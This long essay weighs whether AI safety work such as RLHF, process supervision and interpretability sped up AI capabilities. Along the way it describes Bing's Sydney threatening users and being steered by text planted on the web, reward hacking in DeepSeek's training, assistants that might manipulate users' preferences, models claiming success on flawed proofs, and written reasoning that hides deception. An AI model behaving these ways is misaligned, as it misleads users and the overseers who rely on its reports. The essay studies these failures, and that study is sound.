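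Ordinary benchmarks also don't measure how a chatbot behaves when thousands of people are trying to embarrass its owner, which is what companies worry about most when they release one. One commenter pointed out that average accuracy on harmless questions is a poor guide to this behavior. RLHF could be worth a lot commercially if its main effect is to prevent the worst answers.

Habryka thought Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney and insulted and threatened users in February 2023, was an example of this. He argued that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF for several months and ended up with a product it couldn't sell. But his account of the training relied on a guess by Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI. Even if the guess was right, Sydney differed from ChatGPT in other ways. It could search the web, so users could plant text there to influence it.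 It also repeated itself a lot. Neither text-davinci-002 nor Google's chatbot LaMDA did, although both were trained without reinforcement learning, which suggests that Microsoft had trained Sydney badly. Habryka accepted that poor data was a plausible explanation, but offered to bet that more supervised training without RLHF would still leave much worse failures than ChatGPT's.

Character.AI, a company whose chatbots play fictional characters, is weak evidence that chatbots could impress people without RLHF. A commenter noted that its chatbots impressed people and seemed to rely on prompts and training on role-play dialogue. But he was inferring the training method from the outside, and thought the company might also have used RLHF.

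Others in the discussion thought ChatGPT succeeded because it was convenient and free. OpenAI made it free during what it called a research preview, whereas the earlier models were mainly for developers. One commenter who had tried to hold conversations with text-davinci-002 found ChatGPT clearly better on its first day, but another thought it was about as good as text-davinci-003 and more annoying.

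John Schulman, who led the creation of ChatGPT, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in May 2024 that an outsider with access to GPT-3.5 could have got "pretty close" to ChatGPT with supervised training alone. He said a single round of training on human-written answers would not have been enough, because a model can't fit such data perfectly. The outsider would have needed several rounds in which people edited the model's own answers, which he said looks more like reinforcement learning. He also thought that adding a chat interface to OpenAI's previous RLHF model would have come "decently close", although that model was worse at facts and at recognizing its own limits.

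Schulman's account supports Christiano's view that another method could have worked, but it suggests that the substitute would have been harder than simple imitation. In Schulman's account, the conversational format also did more than provide an interface. Labelers had struggled to decide what it meant to complete a text helpfully, but they had an intuitive idea of how a helpful robot should talk. The format therefore made their task clearer and the model's personality more coherent.

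Schulman also said that GPT-4 had finished training in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT came out. Christiano expected that people would have discovered how good language models had become by GPT-4's release at the latest. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 weeks after ChatGPT. If GPT-4 would have had the same effect on investors, ChatGPT brought the surge in investment forward by at most 15 weeks, and AGI by less, since other research was continuing. Habryka's upper estimates would then be too high. But GPT-4 had also gone through RLHF, so this argument limits only the effect of releasing ChatGPT, not the effect of RLHF.

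### From chatbots to reasoning models

RLHF may also have sped up AI in a way the 2023 discussion hardly considered. Some of the algorithms companies now use for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards came to language models through RLHF.

InstructGPT and text-davinci-003 used *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), which Schulman and others at OpenAI had published in 2017. Let ρ be the probability of a word under the updated model divided by its probability before the update, and let A, the *advantage*, be how much better the result was than expected. PPO maximizes

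min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" keeps ρ within the given limits. With ε at 0.2, there is no further gain from making a good word more than 20 percent likelier in one update, which prevents large, damaging changes. To know what result to expect, PPO normally trains a second network, the *critic*, which can be as large as the model itself.

In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which removed the critic, and later used it for R1, its reasoning model of January 2025. The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If one answer in four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong answer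 has an advantage of −0.58. GRPO kept PPO's clipping and RLHF's drift penalty, but for mathematics R1's reward came from checking the final answer.

The methods used to train reasoning models have a clear lineage, but much of it lies outside safety research. OpenAI developed PPO as a general algorithm and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. The penalty for drifting from the starting model is more closely tied to RLHF, but researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University dropped it in 2025 from DAPO, their variant of GRPO, because a model that learns to reason has to move far from where it started.

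RLHF probably contributed more through engineering and experience. Christiano recalls that the first language-model project, finished in 2019 by his colleague Geoffrey Irving's team, required "significant infrastructure" for working with such models. By 2022, according to Schulman, instruction following was OpenAI's flagship reinforcement-learning effort, and the first fine-tuned versions of GPT-4 used everything the company had built for it. He also credited post-training with most of GPT-4's improvement in the year after its release, about 100 points on a chess-style rating scale, where a lead of that size means winning 64 percent of comparisons. The gains came from more and better data and repeated rounds of deployment, as well as the training method.

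How much time this saved again depends on what others would have done. Schulman told Patel that he had moved his team to language models because of GPT-3's success. Christiano had already argued that Schulman would have made the move without RLHF and built something equally good. Habryka replied that Schulman was motivated by safety and might have stayed away if someone had convinced him that RLHF would speed up commercialization. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress*, an undated essay, says RLHF was crucial to making language models useful five years after researchers proposed it, but does not estimate how long others would have taken. A long delay seems unlikely for reasoning models, because reinforcement learning was already a large field and a mathematical answer that a program can check is an obvious source of reward.

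### What would separate the two views

An experiment on GPT-3.5 could settle much of the disagreement about imitation. OpenAI would give one copy repeated supervised training and another RLHF, spending the same amount on each. It would then offer both, with the same chat interface, to ordinary users and to people trying to provoke bad behavior. The share of users who came back and the rate of embarrassing failures would be more informative than benchmark scores. If the supervised copy did nearly as well on both measures, Christiano would be right that ChatGPT did not need RLHF. If it failed the way Sydney did despite good data, Habryka's estimate of RLHF's share would look reasonable.

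Habryka said he would be more convinced that RLHF was inevitable if organizations without ties to Christiano's group had started their own RLHF teams. DeepMind used the method for Sparrow, a chatbot it described in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT. But Irving had moved to DeepMind by then and co-wrote the Sparrow paper, so Sparrow isn't an independent case. Internal records from Google, Meta and other companies could show when they first planned to use RLHF and whether they got the idea from OpenAI's papers.

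The most useful records for the investment estimate would be the budgets Google and Microsoft had planned before ChatGPT's release and the changes they made before GPT-4 came out. Public deals are harder to interpret. Microsoft's $10 billion agreement followed ChatGPT by about two months, but GPT-4 already existed, and Christiano thought that it and other products accounted for much of OpenAI's value. It would also help to know what the additional money paid for. Habryka's estimate depends heavily on his guess that this money did three to five times as much for AGI as other AI spending. That guess would be hard to defend if most of the money went into adding chatbots to search engines and office software.

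## Checking reasoning step by step

A language model can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and a developer who rewards only correct answers will reinforce that reasoning. *Outcome supervision* judges a solution by its final result alone, while *process supervision* judges each step. In 2022 and 2023, researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI compared the two, partly for safety reasons, and the OpenAI team reported that process supervision was safer and better at finding correct answers. However, DeepSeek chose outcome supervision to train its reasoning model R1.

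### Scoring the same answer both ways

Suppose a 64-liter tank holds 16 liters of water, and a model has to say what fraction of the tank is full. It writes:

1. The fraction is 16/64.
2. Cross out the 6 on the top and the 6 on the bottom.
3. The answer is 1/4.

The answer is right, but the method is nonsense, since it would also turn 12/24 into 1/4. The table compares this solution with a sound one and with one that goes wrong only at the end. A step gets a 1 if everything up to that point is correct.

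| Solution | Outcome score | Step scores |
|---|---|---|
| Divides top and bottom by 16, answers 1/4 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Crosses out the 6s, answers 1/4 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| Divides top and bottom by 16, answers 1/3 | 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Outcome supervision gives the first two solutions the same score, and it gives the third no credit for its two good steps. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, defines the process reward as a sum over the steps, so the three solutions score 3, 1 and 2. But with a plain sum, a model could raise its score by padding a solution with trivial correct steps.

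The safety argument for process supervision is that people endorse the reasoning as well as the result. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman et al., 2022) gives the example of an assistant trained to maximize its users' overall satisfaction, which might learn to steer them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead judge each action when the assistant takes it, changing their preferences later does not increase the reward for that action, so training does not encourage the manipulation. Process supervision also favors steps that people can understand, whereas outcome supervision favors any strategy that scores well, even if people cannot understand it.

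This protection depends on the judges understanding the task. A company can improve a chip layout by measuring its area and power use, but only an expert could judge each design decision. Uesato and colleagues also caution that the reasoning a model writes down may differ from the computation that produces its answer. A person could therefore approve every written step and still miss a deception.

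### Right answers for the wrong reasons

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind tested the two approaches on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. They started from a model with 70 billion parameters. For the outcome-based version, they had the model write 96 solutions to each problem and trained it on those that reached the right answer. For the process-based version, they trained it to imitate complete solutions written by people.

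They measured two kinds of error. The final-answer error is the share of problems the system got wrong. The reasoning error is the share of correctly answered problems in which human raters found at least one wrong step. In one such case, a model wrote that there are "2 days in a day" and still got the right number of face masks. At test time, each system again generated 96 solutions, then chose one by majority vote or with a reward model.

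| Training | How the system chose | Final-answer error | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating full solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating full solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitating full solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

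The two kinds of training gave similar final answers, but training on final answers alone left many more reasoning errors. It also needed far less human-supplied text: one to four tokens (words or parts of words) per problem, compared with hundreds for a full solution. A customer who only wants the final answer therefore has little reason to pay for process supervision. The error rates are rough estimates based on 200 problems per system, and the raters often disagreed. The 11.4 percent figure, for example, would be 4.8 percent if both raters had to object to a step and 18.0 percent if one objection was enough.

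Although the outcome reward model learned only from whether final answers were right, its scores for individual steps unexpectedly agreed more often with human judgments of those steps (85 percent) than with its own training labels (77 percent). Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a sound step is easier for a model than working out the answer. Using this reward model in reinforcement learning, instead of checking the answer directly, reduced the reasoning error of the version that never saw full solutions from 12.4 to 5.5 percent. Much of the benefit of process supervision was therefore available without labeling individual steps.

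They warned that this might not hold outside mathematics. A wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer, so rewarding right answers also discourages wrong steps. But rewarding high satisfaction ratings can encourage a model to manipulate users, since manipulation can raise those ratings.

### A negative alignment tax

In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI repeated the comparison with a stronger model, the harder problems of the MATH benchmark and far more human feedback. Labelers judged about 800,000 steps in model-written solutions. The team used these labels to train a process reward model, which estimates the probability that each step is correct. The score for a whole solution is the product of these probabilities. If the three steps of the sound tank solution got 0.98, 0.97 and 0.99, the solution would score 0.94. The crossed-out version,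 with steps at 0.98, 0.05 and 0.60, would score 0.03.

A language model then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and each reward model picked the solution it scored highest. The process reward model's pick had the right final answer 78.2 percent of the time, compared with 72.4 percent for the outcome reward model. The most common answer was right 69.6 percent of the time. The process reward model's lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from.

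The two reward models had learned from different data, which makes them harder to compare. The outcome model had about ten times as many solutions to learn from, while the process model's training set deliberately included many convincing wrong ones. The team therefore trained smaller reward models on identical solutions, using the large process reward model in place of human labelers. Process supervision still did better at every amount of data. It also did better on 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, scoring 72.9 percent against 63.8 percent for outcome supervision.

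Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage of process supervision to the difficulty of locating mistakes. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so labeling one as wrong gives a reward model little information. They also think their results are consistent with those of Uesato and colleagues, who had only about 10,000 step labels. In the Lightman group's smaller experiments, a little process supervision worked about as well as a lot of outcome supervision, and process supervision did better than outcome supervision as the amount of process data increased.

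OpenAI's researchers concluded that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also performs better. *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), the company's announcement of the work, adds the qualifier "at least in the math domain". The claim is about how well a reward model picks from existing solutions. The team did not use the reward models to train the model that wrote the solutions, so the experiment can't show whether such training would make its reasoning sounder or teach it to write steps that merely look correct. The main results also count only final answers. They leave out the share of right answers reached through wrong reasoning, which is the measure on which process supervision had done best at DeepMind.

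None of the problems let the model gain by deceiving or manipulating anyone. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* objected that the experiments were about capability and connected to safety only by analogy. That seems right. The safety argument may be sound, but the experiments tested only the performance half of the claim.

Jan Leike, who co-wrote the announcement, had distinguished the performance tax from the cost of developing an aligned model. In his terms, the experiment found a negative performance tax but did not measure the cost of the 800,000 human judgments.

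### Cheaper labels

Other researchers soon looked for ways to avoid paying for those judgments. A widely used method, introduced by a system called Math-Shepherd, has a model finish the solution many times from a given step. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, gives the resulting label as

step score = continuations that reach the known answer / all continuations.

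If six of eight continuations reach the known answer, the step scores 0.75. This scores steps without a human judge, but the score measures how often a step leads to the right answer, not whether the reasoning is valid. In the tank example, crossing out the 6s is nonsensical but leaves the correct answer, 1/4. Nearly every continuation from there will be right, so the step scores close to 1.

Automatic labels also have practical problems. *GRAIL* (2026), which proposes a way to credit parts of a solution without a separate reward model, notes that step-level reward models beat outcome models on complex benchmarks, but that training them on automatically produced data often makes them worse. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites a 2024 finding that existing process reward models usually failed to generalize to problems harder than those in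 GSM8K and MATH. On those harder problems, they did worse than *critics*, general language models asked to review a solution step by step.

### Why DeepSeek used outcome rewards

DeepSeek used a much simpler method for R1, rewarding verifiable results in mathematics and code. It gave equal weight to a reward for putting the reasoning between markers, but neither reward depended on whether the reasoning was correct. With this training alone, an early version called R1-Zero improved from 15.6 to 77.9 percent on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high-school students. It also learned to check its own work and try other approaches, though its reasoning was often hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese.

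*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) lists process reward models among its unsuccessful attempts and gives three reasons. First, a single step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to tell whether a step is correct, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a learned reward model leads to *reward hacking*, in which the model being trained finds answers that score well without being good. Retraining the reward model to prevent this takes more computing and complicates the process.

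DeepSeek gives no measurements from the failed attempt, so it is hard to judge how thorough it was. The company did encounter reward hacking elsewhere in the project. It used learned reward models for helpfulness and safety, but used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 training steps because longer use seemed to lead to hacking.

DeepSeek's conclusion is consistent with the OpenAI result. DeepSeek agreed that process reward models are good at ranking finished answers, which is what Lightman and colleagues had tested. But it found that in large-scale reinforcement learning, the benefit was too small to justify the extra computation.

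The finished R1 scored 97.3 percent on MATH-500, the same 500 problems on which OpenAI's process reward model had reached 78.2 percent by choosing from 1,860 solutions. Most of that difference is unrelated to how the two companies supervised reasoning, because DeepSeek-V3, which shared R1's base model but was not a reasoning model, already scored 90.2 percent. Still, the comparison shows how quickly a six-point advantage can lose its commercial value.

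A safety method can therefore improve performance, but by less than the same money would if spent on a method without the safety benefit. Suppose a developer could spend $1 million on step labels and gain six points on a benchmark, or spend it on more training with outcome rewards and gain ten. Process supervision has a negative tax compared with doing nothing, but it gains four fewer points than the alternative. A developer deciding what to fund will care about the second comparison, which the OpenAI experiment did not include.

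R1 is also evidence that process supervision did little to speed up the development of reasoning models, because DeepSeek built a strong one without it. This is weaker evidence about other companies, whose methods may differ. The OpenAI project did give capability researchers a useful test set, which DeepSeek used to track R1's progress. This capability spillover was modest, since another set of 500 problems would probably have worked as well.

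### Proofs have no final answer to check

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek returned to judging reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) explains that rewards for final answers had brought models close to the maximum score in competitions with numerical answers, but the same models still wrote invalid proofs and often accepted proofs with obvious flaws. A program can't grade a proof written in ordinary language by looking at its last line, so checking final answers was no longer enough.

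The team trained a *verifier*, a language model that lists the problems in a proof and gives it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor gaps and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. It gives the whole proof a single score, so this isn't strictly step-by-step supervision, but the score depends on the reasoning. Mathematicians first scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned more reward the closer its scores came to theirs. But a verifier could give a bad proof the right score while inventing the flaws. The team therefore trained a second checker, a *meta-verifier*, to judge whether the reported flaws existed and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by that judgment. The average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier, rose from 0.85 to 0.96. Some of that rise could come from the verifier learning what the meta-verifier rates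 highly rather than from better analyses.

The model that writes proofs had a related fault. When asked to assess its own work, it tended to claim success even where the verifier easily found errors. The team changed its reward to

R = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment score,

where the self-assessment scores well only if it matches the verifier's opinion and describes real flaws. If the model writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect, it gets nothing. If it writes the same proof and correctly explains what is wrong with it, it gets 0.24. A complete proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The reward makes admitting a mistake pay better than hiding it, which is a property that safety researchers want, and DeepSeek adopted it because a model that can find its own errors can also fix them.

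According to the mathematicians who graded its best proofs, DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, compared with 90 for the best human participant. These results took a great deal of computing, because for each problem the system began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. The scores therefore don't separate the effect of training from the effect of search, though the search also relied on the model's ability to judge proofs.

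Work from 2026 uses step-level checks in more limited ways. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes process reward models as central to test-time scaling, which means using more computation on a question to get a better answer. It also finds that a model rewarded only for correctly judging whole solutions gets better at judging individual steps, much as DeepMind's outcome reward model did. *Recycling Failures* (2026) treats ranking finished answers as the standard use of process reward models, but uses one to find where a failed solution went wrong and build training data from it.

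Several groups are trying to bring step scores back into reinforcement learning without the hacking that worried DeepSeek. In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) give credit for the correct opening steps of solutions that later fail. *VeriGate* (2026) tries to add step scores to GRPO, the algorithm used for R1, while keeping the reliability of checked final answers. Another method, described in the survey of reasoning models, adds a reward for good reasoning in programming tasks only when the finished program is correct, so a model gets no extra reward for persuasive steps that lead to a broken program.

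Programs can also do some of the checking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that learned step scorers reintroduce the risk of gaming that checked answers had removed, and proposes replacing them with fixed rules that a program can test. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a verifier for proofs written in ordinary language, using step labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check every line of a proof. Such labels cost less than experts' time and are harder to game than a model's judgments.

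As checking becomes easier, people judge less of the reasoning themselves. In the last two rounds of training DeepSeekMath-V2, automatic labels replaced the mathematicians entirely, though the labels had agreed well with the mathematicians' judgments in spot checks. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* offers a safety reason for relying on trained checkers. It proposes training them on problems that people can judge and then using them on harder ones, so that supervision can continue once systems surpass human ability. In mathematics, replacing human judgment with an accurate checker may lose little, since a step only needs to be valid. But no program can confirm that an action was acceptable when an AI agent sends emails or spends money. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that work on such agents estimates the value of each action from its eventual outcome, which would reward an agent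 for misleading a customer if that led to a good result.

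## Interpretability as a source of new architectures and training signals

Checking a model's written reasoning helps only if the writing matches the computation behind the answer. *Interpretability* research studies that computation directly, by working out what the numbers inside a neural network represent and how the network uses them. Many safety researchers hope it will eventually show whether a system is deceiving people. It has also contributed to capability research. In 2022 and 2023, designers of more efficient language models drew on a finding from Anthropic about how models continue patterns. In 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire trained a model to make fewer false claims, using signals from inside the model as the reward.

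### Induction heads

Most large language models are *transformers*, whose layers contain *attention heads*. At each token, an attention head compares that token with all the earlier ones and copies information from the best matches. This lets a model use a detail from many pages back, but the number of comparisons grows with the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about half a million comparisons per head, and one of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million.

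An *induction head* continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. After "A B … A", it makes "B" more likely. If a story introduces Lena Ortiz and "Lena" appears again a page later, an induction head raises the probability of "Ortiz", even if the full name never appeared in the training data.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) explains how two heads in different layers do this together. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Ortiz" is marked as "came after Lena". At the second "Lena", the other head finds the token with that record and raises the probability of "Ortiz". The rule works even on random tokens because it doesn't depend on what A and B are. The team used repeated random sequences to identify the heads.

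The team suspected that induction heads account for most *in-context learning*, which is a model's ability to pick up a task or pattern from the prompt without further training. They measured it by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In 34 transformers, the heads formed early in training, during the same short period when in-context learning improved sharply. When the team changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the improvement shifted with them. Disabling the heads in small models removed much of the ability, but the evidence for large models was only correlational.

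Later work has extended the causal evidence somewhat. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that disabling all the induction heads in three models made them worse at predicting made-up token sequences. The models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Disabling the same number of other heads made little difference. These models are still small by current standards, and predicting made-up sequences may depend on induction heads more than predicting ordinary text does.

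Olsson and her colleagues did this work for safety reasons. They hoped that knowing which internal structures produce a model's outputs would help fix safety problems and anticipate new ones. They were particularly concerned about in-context learning because it makes a model's behavior harder to predict after a long prompt. The work identified a simple skill that seemed to explain much of what transformers do well, although they weren't trying to build a better architecture.

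### H3 and Hyena

Other researchers were looking for something cheaper than attention. One candidate was the *state space model*, which keeps a running summary of the text and updates it at each token:

x_i = A x_(i−1) + B u_i, y_i = C x_i + D u_i.

Here u_i is the new input, x_i is the summary, y_i is the output, and A, B, C and D are tables of numbers that training can adjust. The summary has a fixed size, so the computation needed to process a text grows almost in proportion to its length. But in 2022, these models were clearly worse than transformers at predicting language.

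*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used two small tests to find out why. In the induction-head test, a model sees 30 tokens and must recall which one followed a special marker. In the associative recall test, it sees pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". The team chose them because the Anthropic researchers had argued that the skill behind them accounts for most in-context learning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from two-layer models, including two existing state space models, S4D and Gated State Spaces.

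| Model | Induction-head test | Recall of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| S4D | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

The team concluded that the existing models lacked two abilities: storing the token that follows a particular event, and comparing tokens from different parts of a text. They designed H3, a new type of layer, to supply both. From each token it computes three signals, Q, K and V, and combines them as

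Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V).

The short memory holds the last few tokens, and the long memory can hold something for the rest of the text. The next table shows in simplified form how the layer answers the question about "a". The layer stores a value in the long memory only if the token before it was "a", and reads it out only when the current token is "a".

| Token | a | 2 | c | 4 | b | 3 | d | 1 | a |
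|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was the previous token "a"? | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long memory | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Is the current token "a"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Output | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

H3 also did better than other state space models on real text. The usual measure is *perplexity*, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among, so lower is better. With about 125 million parameters, H3 reached a perplexity of 21.0, compared with 20.6 for a transformer, 24.0 for Gated State Spaces and 24.9 for S4D. A hybrid that kept two attention layers and used H3 for the rest beat the transformer, reaching 19.6. The team built hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters, and one with 1.3 billion generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a similar transformer.

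The hybrid result is weaker evidence for H3's design than it seems, because two ordinary attention layers can apparently do most of what the new layer was designed to do. When the team also gave Gated State Spaces two attention layers, its perplexity fell to 19.8, only 0.2 above that of the H3 hybrid. Without attention, the gap between the two designs was three points.

Poli, Massaroli and colleagues (2023), in *Hyena Hierarchy*, removed attention completely. Their operator, Hyena, alternates multiplication with *convolutions*, which mix each token with earlier ones using weights that depend on how far back they are. They describe their design tests as "grounded in recent work on mechanistic interpretability" and made them harder by using more symbols and longer sequences. The tests guided design choices. Of the several ways the team tried to define the convolution weights, the one they adopted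 did best on recall, by a margin that grew with the length of the text. On recall over about 131,000 tokens, Hyena was right 97.2 percent of the time, while the other attention-free models they tried were right less than 3 percent of the time.

In ordinary language modeling, Hyena roughly matched a transformer with 355 million parameters while using about 20 percent less training compute. It was 100 times as fast as optimized attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but no faster on texts below about 4,000 tokens. The team tested only models with fewer than a billion parameters.

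### A test that was too easy

Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found in *Zoology* that recall still separated H3 and Hyena from transformers, even though both had nearly perfect scores on associative recall tests. They trained 17 language models of several designs and looked at which tokens the attention-free ones predicted badly. About 82 percent of the gap between these models and those with attention came from the 6.4 percent of tokens that completed a word pair, like "Lena Ortiz", that had already appeared in the text but was rare in training. On these tokens, a transformer with 70 million parameters did better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

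The earlier tests made recall too easy because each sequence had only one question, always in the same place, and the vocabulary had fewer than 50 tokens. Real text requires a model to recall many tokens, at unpredictable distances and from a large vocabulary. A convolution has difficulty with this because its weights are the same for every text, while the distance between the two mentions of "Lena" varies. Attention computes which tokens match in each new text.

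Arora and colleagues proposed a harder test, *multi-query associative recall*, with several questions at varying positions. They proved that to pass this test, the convolution-based models they studied need to become wider as the text gets longer, while attention doesn't. They suggested letting the input determine how the model mixes tokens, at least in some layers. Hybrids that applied attention only to repeated word pairs closed 97.4 percent of the gap.

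Researchers have kept using tests of this kind. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in the same month as *Zoology*, is a state space model in which the input controls what stays in the running summary. Gu and Dao, who had been one of two lead authors on H3, tested Mamba on an induction-head task and credited that task to the Anthropic research. In 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot AI used multi-query recall as one of the small-scale tests for Kimi Linear. By then, companies were releasing large hybrid models. Kimi Linear and Alibaba's Qwen3-Next, also from 2025, combine each attention layer with about three layers that use less compute, and Alibaba kept a similar design for Qwen3.5 in 2026.

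### How much the architectures owe to interpretability

The designers acknowledged the influence of interpretability research, and the tests affected what they built. But interpretability researchers did not invent the recall test. Fu and colleagues cite a 2016 paper for it, and Arora and colleagues trace the idea to 1969 work on memory. The induction-head research gave the designers a reason to believe that this test mattered for language, and an account of how attention passes it.

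Architecture researchers would probably have reached the same conclusion before long. *Zoology* located the problem by sorting a model's mistakes, which doesn't require looking inside the model. This evidence isn't fully independent, because Arora and colleagues already knew the recall tests and worked in the same Stanford group as the H3 team. Still, anyone comparing a transformer with a model that uses less compute could have noticed that the second model failed to recall names.

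To estimate the size of the effect, suppose that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance every year. A lasting saving of 20 percent, as Hyena achieved at its largest size, would then be worth log₂(1/0.8) years, or about four months. This would be the counterfactual speed-up only if every leading developer had adopted Hyena and nobody else would have found an equal saving. Neither seems to be true. The hybrids that developers did adopt save more on long texts, but they rely heavily on earlier work on state space models and on keeping some attention. Interpretability might account for a few weeks of progress on this component, and the figure could well be close to zero.

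### Whether to publish

H3 and Hyena gave interpretability researchers a practical reason to worry that their work could make AI more capable. In 2023, the safety researchers Lawrence Chan and Marius Hobbhahn proposed deciding case by case whether to publish a finding, according to how much it helps alignment relative to capability. They wrote that interpretability could raise capability by directly producing a better design, by giving capability researchers an idea, as happened with H3, or by providing tools that speed up their experiments.

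Chan and Hobbhahn proposed that researchers first show risky findings to a few trusted people and publish safe ones widely. Researchers could post findings of intermediate risk on a forum whose readers mostly care about alignment, or release them as a preprint without submitting it to a conference. Chan and Hobbhahn thought basic insights into how networks work carried the most risk, because such insights can change how people design or train models. They were less worried about methods that only detect something, such as probes, and least worried about new examples of a known phenomenon.

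They also warned against treating a good record as proof of safety, because a few findings probably have most of the impact. Suppose one paper in a hundred speeds up capability research by ten weeks and the rest have no effect. A group that publishes 20 papers then has an 82 percent chance that none of them speeds it up, even though the average speedup is a tenth of a week per paper. The group could easily conclude that publishing is safe when it has just been lucky.

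Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, called for keeping findings private if they could significantly advance capability. He suggested that researchers at different organizations form a network, share results freely within it, and promise not to use them to build stronger systems. He didn't think the field was close to such findings in 2023, and he accepted that secrecy would slow its growth. But he expected that interpretability would lead to serious capability improvements before it became good enough to make AI safe, so researchers would need to stop sharing their work openly before then. He also thought it far more important to stop publishing research meant to advance capability directly.

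The usual reply was that hardly any of these advances reach leading models. Researchers had credited interpretability with new designs for years, but almost none of those designs had worked at larger scale. Secrecy, on the other hand, prevents newcomers from learning from the work, outsiders from correcting it, and academics from building careers on it. A result that helps capability and interpretability equally might still make a larger relative difference to interpretability, since far fewer people work on it.

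Several people objected to this reply at the time, pointing out that interpretability had produced few useful alignment methods either. Both failures may have happened because researchers still understood very little about what goes on inside a network. If so, the past record is weak evidence of what will happen when the tools improve. Someone who could read a network well enough to find hidden goals might also be able to see which parts of it waste computation.

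However, capability researchers can often get an improvement from more data or computing power, so one more idea may add little. Alignment researchers have fewer alternatives, so a single workable method could help them a lot. This argument is strongest for findings about deception or goals and weaker for general findings about efficiency, and this difference also matters when choosing what to research.

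Events since 2023 have weakened the claim that nothing from interpretability research reaches leading models. H3 and Hyena did not become standard, but large models now use hybrid designs whose developers relied partly on recall tests. The strongest argument for publishing the induction-head paper is that these tests had other origins, so keeping the paper private would probably have delayed the hybrids very little. It would also have withheld a result that many later interpretability researchers built on.

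### Using a model's internal signals as a reward

Goodfire's method aims to improve training itself. The claims in a long answer about history or medicine are more expensive to check than the answer to a mathematics problem, because a person or a large model with web search has to look them up.

*Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) instead used a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's *activations*, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Earlier research had found that activations often contain information about whether a claim is true, even when the model states the claim confidently. Goodfire's method, reinforcement learning from feature rewards (RLFR), trains the model to act on this information.

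The team worked with Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google with 12 billion parameters, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. They first had Gemini 2.5 Pro, a stronger Google model with access to web search, pick out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and mark the false ones. They then trained probes to predict these labels from Gemma's activations. After that, the system works in four steps:

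1. One probe finds the words in an answer that make a checkable claim.
2. A second probe estimates the probability that the claim is false.
3. If the probability is high enough, the system asks Gemma whether to keep the claim, retract it or correct it, and Gemma writes a short response.
4. A third probe scores retractions and a fourth scores corrections. The score serves as the reward in training.

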